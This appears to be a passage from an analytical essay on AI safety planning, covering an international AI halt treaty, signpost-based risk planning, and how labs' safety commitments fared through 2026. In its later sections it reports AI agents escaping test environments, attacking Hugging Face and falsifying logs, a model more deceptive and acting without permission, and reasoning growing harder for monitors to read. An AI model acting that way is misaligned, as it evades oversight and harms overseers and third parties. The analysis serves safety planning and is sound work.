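A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape detection and could break the limit in less than two weeks. That wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. If danger begins at 100 times the limit, the same cluster would need three years to reach that level. So inspectors have to find every cluster that could otherwise train a dangerous system undetected, which is a narrower condition than finding every chip.

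Inspectors also have to know what declared chips are doing. They could measure power use, install cameras, or rerun part of the owner's work to check that it matches the declaration. They could also connect chips with slow cables, which would obstruct training but still allow finished models to run, because training needs far more communication between chips. Eventually the chips might report how their owners use them, but Scher and colleagues think reliable versions would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

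Counting and monitoring chips is the best-supported condition on the list. Many of the tools already exist, and nuclear inspectors use thousands of seals and more than a thousand cameras. The weakest point is secret military sites. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive facilities, which makes signing easier for governments but also gives them somewhere to cheat.

### Finding violations and responding to them

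To find violations, the draft relies on chip inspections, asylum for whistleblowers, each country's own spies, and inspectors' access to researchers. Researchers are in some ways easier to keep track of than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

If a country suspects a secret project, it can ask for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block a US request to inspect a Chinese site, and vice versa. A refusal would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show what was inside the building. This is a serious weakness because the treaty's two most important members are also the most capable of cheating.

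Whether spies and whistleblowers expose a hidden project in time depends on how long it takes to complete. Suppose they have a 50% chance each year of exposing it. They would then have an 87.5% chance of catching a three-year project before it finished, but only a 50% chance of catching a one-year project. Slower projects also give the other members of the halt more time to respond.

The response would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could end with members disrupting a project by force. The threat is fairly credible against a small country that depends on imported chips. It is less credible against the United States or China because, as with deterrence, a government would have to risk war with a nuclear power. The council can't easily help, since the accused country could veto a finding that it had broken the treaty.

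Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a country from acting alone in self-defence, and they note that putting chips in known locations makes them easier to disable. For its two leading members, the halt therefore still depends on a threat of sabotage, though one backed by better information than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would have at the start. Both strategies would be much weaker if neither government were willing to carry out such a threat.

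### When the same chips can do more

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate used by Scher and colleagues. If that continued for three years, developers would need one twenty-seventh as much. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could then train in about six weeks a model that would previously have taken three years. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the size limit for undeclared clusters from 16 chips to less than one.

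The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. This ban is much harder to verify than the chip rules. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI, and one large advance might come without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone accounted for about two years' worth of progress. Researchers in hiding, with few chips for experiments, would probably progress more slowly than companies do now, but nobody knows how much more slowly.

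If algorithms improve anyway, the treaty's director-general can lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. Protection against better algorithms therefore depends, like the treaty itself, on the two governments continuing to agree.

A limit on training also does little about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that if that changed, inspectors would have to police how people use AI as well as how they train it, which might be impossible. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. The attack shows that models can already do harm without further training. It doesn't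 show that they can do AI research unaided, but it is a reason to doubt that a limit designed in 2025 would still be enough.

### Lasting long enough and ending safely

How long a halt must last depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want a treaty that can last for decades. A treaty with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 54% chance of lasting twenty years. Barnett and Scher say a halt would have to be sturdier than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to survive changes of government.

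The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more encouraging precedent, with 191 members and more than fifty years in force. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has survived those failures, but it might not survive a similar failure of an AI halt if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence.

Barnett and Scher suggest several requirements for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. They admit that the halt isn't a complete strategy, because it leaves most of what comes afterwards undecided.

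The halt might also slow the research needed to end it, if Amodei is right that researchers need capable models to learn much about alignment. Researchers could still study existing models, and the treaty could allow larger training runs for safety tests, but researchers couldn't freely build the next generation to check whether their methods still worked. If alignment can only advance alongside capabilities, the halt can't end safely until people find some other way to learn about alignment.

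The United States and China would both have to approve ending the halt, which protects against one of them declaring the problem solved too soon. But a government that lost patience could leave the agreement. The draft allows limits on chip production so that members don't build up enough spare hardware for a sudden race if one leaves.

### What a halt would cost

Even a successful halt would deprive people of whatever more capable AI might have done for medicine, science and incomes, and a comparison that counts only catastrophes leaves this out. Scher and colleagues reply that everyone could keep using existing models, and that the treaty would allow specialised systems for work such as drug discovery. This reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, since some benefits may need more capable general systems. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead and that AI companies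 and financial markets would suffer. They think these sacrifices are worth making to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction, though the sacrifices would be harder to justify to someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand.

A halt could also concentrate power. Two governments would decide what AI research is legal almost everywhere, monitor large computers, and keep track of scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built on the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is still decades away, the surveillance would start immediately even though there might have been time for less intrusive measures. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of lock-in as the same under a halt as under Light-Touch.

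Critics can add that a halt would stop law-abiding companies while secret projects continue. Scher and colleagues agree that hidden facilities could undermine a halt, but treat this as a reason to start soon, because they think large secret ones probably don't exist yet. Starting soon, however, means acting before the public has seen a disaster that would persuade it to accept the sacrifices involved.

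### Does a halt need the fewest conditions?

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens reads Barnett and Scher as showing that their halt depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways, though he says they don't put it exactly like that. Their paper lists seven ways the National Project could fail but has no matching list for the halt, which can easily make the halt seem to need less. The halt also has seven conditions, listed above, so the two strategies are equal by this count.

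A shorter list of conditions wouldn't by itself make a plan more likely to work. Suppose one plan has three conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, and another has eight, each with a 95% chance. If the conditions are independent, the first plan has a 12.5% chance of working (0.5^3) and the second about 66% (0.95^8). Each of the first plan's conditions would need about an 87% chance of holding for the two plans to be equally likely to work.

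Dickens is right that a halt could come about in several ways. Governments could negotiate one directly, agree to one after an accident, or turn to one when a National Project or a period of mutual sabotage became too dangerous. Any one of these routes would be enough, but once the halt begins, it needs controls on chips and research, inspections, and enforcement to work together.

A better argument for the halt is that meeting one of its conditions tends to make the others more likely to be met. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the United States and China agree and, if they do, an independent 90% chance that each of the other six conditions is met. The halt then has about a 5% chance of working. If a frightening accident raised the chance of agreement to 60%, the halt's chance of working would rise to 32%. It would probably rise further, because governments frightened enough to sign would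 also be more willing to admit inspectors and punish cheating. The National Project's conditions tend to conflict. The United States has to move fast to keep its lead but slowly to solve alignment, and the closer it gets to a decisive advantage, the more reason its rivals have to attack.

A halt also involves conflicting aims, since stricter inspections make cheating harder but governments less willing to sign. It still seems the better strategy for someone who expects alignment to take decades, if a failed attempt wouldn't make matters much worse. For someone who expects alignment to take a few years, a slowdown like the one Amodei proposes could achieve much of the benefit with fewer demands on China and less surveillance.

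Both could support the off switch, because countries can start tracking chips and preparing inspections before they agree to stop anything. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would be useful even if a full treaty never followed. But holding an off switch in reserve adds the condition that governments recognise the danger early enough to use it. Scher and colleagues reject the idea of pausing later because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

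## What to do about a weak condition, and how earlier plans fared

If a plan depends on a weak condition, the planner can watch the condition, strengthen it, prepare for its failure, or give up the plan. The last three steps of assumption-based planning, the RAND method, cover all of these options except giving up the plan.

### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

A signpost is an observable event or measurement that warns that an assumption is failing. Dewar and his colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. One of their examples is Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Prices could collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved, because European countries might then drop an informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their gas market. Shell's planners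 identified people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The appointment was a good signpost because it was public, and no government would make it just to mislead an oil company. The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios, so it may flatter the planners.

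A shaping action makes an assumption more likely to hold, while a hedging action prepares for its failure. Picnic hosts can't prevent rain, but they can clear a space indoors and put the barbecue under the eaves. They can wait until it rains to carry the table inside. Shell hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier.

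Hedging takes more work because planners have to imagine that the condition has failed and then plan again. Eight conditions can fail in 255 combinations (2^8 − 1), so Dewar and his colleagues advise planners to consider one failure at a time unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. In AI strategies, conditions that could fail from the same cause are an obvious exception.

Hedging can also undermine shaping. Someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. Similarly, if an AI company builds strong filters in case its tests miss a dangerous capability, its managers might feel safe cutting the tests.

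### Testing the tests

The condition "evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities" can be restated so that evidence could count against it, as in "before the company releases a model, its tests find any dangerous capability that users could get out of it". The company and the figures that follow are invented.

The number of dangerous capabilities that testers find is a poor signpost, because finding none could mean that the model is safe or that the tests are bad. Counting how often the model mentions being tested isn't much better, because the count would also fall if the model became more dangerous by learning not to mention it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

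A better test uses cases where somebody knows the answer. One team makes 20 copies of the model and trains each to hide a different harmless skill that is about as hard to detect as a dangerous one. A second team, which doesn't know the skills, tries to find them. The signpost is the number of skills it finds, and the threshold is 18. If the testers find 95% of hidden skills on average, they will score below 18 about 7.5% of the time, so monthly checks would produce roughly one false alarm a year. If their success rate has dropped to 70%, they will reach 18 only about 3.5% of the time, so the company would almost certainly notice the drop.

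Even a perfect score wouldn't show that testers can find every hidden skill, because testers who miss 14% of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20. A skill that a model has learned on its own to hide may also be harder to find than one that researchers have planted.

A second signpost shows when testers have failed to get a model's best performance. After each release, the company pays outsiders to try the same tasks, and the signpost is triggered if they score more than 10 percentage points higher than the company's own testers did. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the software around GPT-6 Astra changed its score by as much as 37 points. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no test team can get as much out of a model as internet users will after release, so some gap is normal and companies should set their danger thresholds low enough to allow for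 it. The outsiders' results come too late to affect the release of the model they tested, but they can help make the next release safer.

The plan also needs a named person who must act. Suppose this is Ruth Meyer, the head of evaluations. If the testers find fewer than 18 skills, she stops the release the same day, without asking the launch manager. A deputy has the same duty when she is away.

A rule OpenAI adopted in August 2026 shows how to handle inconclusive evidence by making a pause the default. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about what a model is doing. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, its safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that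 the alarm is false. But because the rule gives the duty to pause to several teams, each can more easily wait for another to act.

### What has to start before the warning

Dewar and his colleagues decide when to act by asking whether there will be a warning before a condition fails, and whether it will come early enough. An action can wait if it would take effect in the time between the warning and the failure. If there will be no warning, the action can wait only if the planners could complete it quickly enough after the failure.

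The interval between checks also matters. Let W be the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the harm, D the interval between checks, and L the action's lead time. The action can safely wait only if:

L ≤ W − D

Suppose Meyer expects four months between the first sign that the tests are slipping and the release of a model for which a mistake could be catastrophic. Monthly checks leave her three months.

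| Action | Kind | Lead time | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give testers two more weeks with the model | Shaping | 2 weeks | After a warning |
| Recruit and vet outside specialists | Shaping | 5 months | Now |
| Build tests from situations in real use | Shaping | 6 months | Now |
| Arrange a limited release to trusted customers | Hedging | 1 month | After a warning |
| Build filters that treat the model as dangerous | Hedging | 6 months | Now |
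| Save enough money to survive a missed launch | Hedging | 1 year | Now |

Less frequent checks would leave less time to respond to a warning. The forum post *openai preparedness framework*, about OpenAI's first safety framework, describes tests at least every time effective computing power doubles. If doubling took six months, a four-month warning period could begin and end between two tests.

Some quick actions can't be put off either. OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, since the model could learn to hide any reasoning they penalize. Setting this up may take only a day, but it has to be done before the training run.

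### Giving up the plan

Dewar and his colleagues also present their method as a way to recognise when to drop a plan. The time to do so is when a necessary condition is failing and no shaping or hedging action can take effect soon enough. Meyer's company could decide that if its testers find fewer than 12 of the 20 skills in two successive models, it will stop using its tests to justify releasing models. It could then treat every model above a certain size as dangerous, or stop training larger ones. The company will switch to either new plan more readily if it has already worked out the details.

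Setting the threshold in advance helps because the decision will be harder later. By the time the count falls, the company may have announced a launch date and spent a lot of money. If the count drops from 19 to 18, then to 17 and 16, managers can explain away each small drop, perhaps as an unusually hard batch. With a written threshold, they have to compare the result with the standard they chose before they had a product to defend. If the company publishes the threshold, outsiders can check whether it kept to it.

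Thresholds can still be wrong, and companies do revise them. Between its previous risk report and August 2026, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revisions are reasonable when researchers have learned something, but Meyer's company should make them before it sees the results for the model being tested.

Outsiders also need to be able to check the measurement. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step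 reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity alone would therefore be ambiguous and easy to misreport.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Some companies' safety plans are now old enough to compare with what happened. In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a programme to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the programme a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

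The plan depended on the company giving the team the resources it had promised, and that condition failed. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that month that the team never received its promised share of computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research, which explains the reorganisation but not the missing computing power.

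In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI warned that the research might not succeed but treated the computing power as settled. It set no schedule for providing that power, so nobody could tell after six months whether the company was behind. A quarterly figure for the computer time the team had used would have been a simple way to track this.

The computing power OpenAI promised might not have been enough even if OpenAI had delivered it. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, a fixed amount equal to a fifth of the 2023 total would make up only 1.25% of the total by July 2027. The four-year deadline for the research goal is also July 2027, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has missed it.

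### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

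Anthropic's earlier safety policy depended on two conditions that failed. The first was that tests could show whether a model had crossed a threshold. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove it. The second was that rivals or governments would accept similar limits, so that a pause wouldn't hand the lead to someone else. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

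In *The Checklist* in 2024, Sam Bowman named both dangers, calling for well-calibrated tests and warning that a pause could threaten the company's survival. When tests were inconclusive in May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed the threshold. Doing the same at each stricter level would have been expensive and made the second condition matter even more.

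Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the promise in practice. He still considers the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the original commitment, and expects it to make later agreements between companies and governments harder. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to slow AI development, which depends on companies believing one another's commitments.

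Anthropic replaced the pledge with a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports that outside experts are to review. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. In November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future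 ones. Bowman's fear about survival didn't come true this time, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But six weeks is a mild test, and neither report gives a measurable standard for ending the delay.

### Reasoning that became harder to read

Many safety plans rely on people or other AI models reading a model's chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. This condition has weakened but not failed, because monitors still catch some misbehaviour.

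Researchers had clearly warned of this in July 2025. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, some of them from several leading AI companies, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and said that changes in how companies train models could remove it.

OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If so, every plan that relies on reading future models' reasoning depends on a condition that the plan's own success will weaken. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now measures, during training and before release, how easy its models are to monitor. Its November proposal for common limits would also make ease of monitoring the focus of the first threshold. These steps provide a signpost, but a developer still needs another safeguard ready in case the reasoning becomes unreadable.

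### Test systems that weren't isolated

In 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that their AI systems had escaped from test environments and attacked other computers, as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports. These escapes violated the condition that a model under test can reach only what its developer has chosen.

OpenAI had named the general danger beforehand. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it listed "Undermining Safeguards" among research areas that could pose severe risks but didn't yet meet its criteria for full tracking. OpenAI was still working on tests for these areas, so the warning had no threshold that would have required anyone to act.

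Two OpenAI employees gave a more specific warning months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. They emailed executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They say the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. DT Next carries a *New York Times* article whose reporters saw messages between them, though the employees remain anonymous. They warned about monitoring rather than isolation, but good monitoring might have caught the escape. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and recognises that it has to improve its security faster.

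After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, tightened its isolation and expanded its monitoring. The monitoring uses an estimated 20% more computing power on the activity it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

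In September a model used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot, so isolation had failed again despite the repairs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports OpenAI's claim that its monitoring detected the problem. OpenAI paused training a second time and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. In Dewar's terms, the shaping action had failed and the hedging action had worked, though only OpenAI has described how.

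### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a broader remedy in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

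Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work. Another employee looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. A senior leader is personally responsible for the case and for the response to incidents, which counts in their performance review. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI has to start a prepared procedure for pausing every affected run.

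The proposal has most of what Meyer's company needed: an alarm, a deadline, people with a duty to act, and a default if they don't act. Its weakest condition is probably that a senior manager will use the veto when a launch depends on the run. The executives who heard the two employees' warning reportedly put the release date first. The performance reviews are meant to change that incentive, but the same company conducts them.

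OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. Counting blocked attempts would make a better signpost, because a developer would learn that a model was trying to escape before one succeeded.

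OpenAI has started to put the proposal into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, researchers had to link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds. If that system fails, it blocks all requests.

OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are only unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

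### Conditions that held

Some of the conditions behind Anthropic's old policy did hold. The company put its ASL-3 safeguards in place. It had also hoped its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar frameworks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. California and New York later wrote the idea of such a framework into law.

Anthropic also met a research goal that it had only "moderate confidence" of achieving. In February 2026, it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and finding more weaknesses doesn't mean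 that attackers will find none. But this was a fairer test than most because the company published the standard and the deadline beforehand.

OpenAI's tests also caught a problem before a release. The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and took actions without asking permission. The tests measured alignment rather than dangerous capabilities, but their results changed a commercial decision. Catching this problem doesn't show how many others the tests missed.

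### What four failures can show

The promised computing power, the pledge to pause, readable reasoning and isolated tests are well known largely because they failed. An analyst who knows the outcome can also word a condition to match the failure, then find an old warning that seems to fit. For example, "Undermining Safeguards" is broad enough to fit many events that never happened.

If that warning counts, someone had named three of the four failures beforehand. Three out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99% even in a random sample, and this sample isn't random. It also leaves out warnings about failures that never happened, so it can't show how often a named danger occurs.

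Even a few cases can show that publishing a safety promise doesn't guarantee a company will keep it, and that naming a danger doesn't guarantee anyone will act on it. Superalignment and the pledge to pause both depended on the planner's own conduct, a factor that RAND's Army study left out.

A better record would start with lists that people wrote before they knew the outcome. Anthropic's archive of former goals is a small example, since it preserves each goal's original wording, target date and stated confidence. However, the company chooses the goals and also archives goals it has substantially changed, so a reader has to check which ones it met and which it rewrote.
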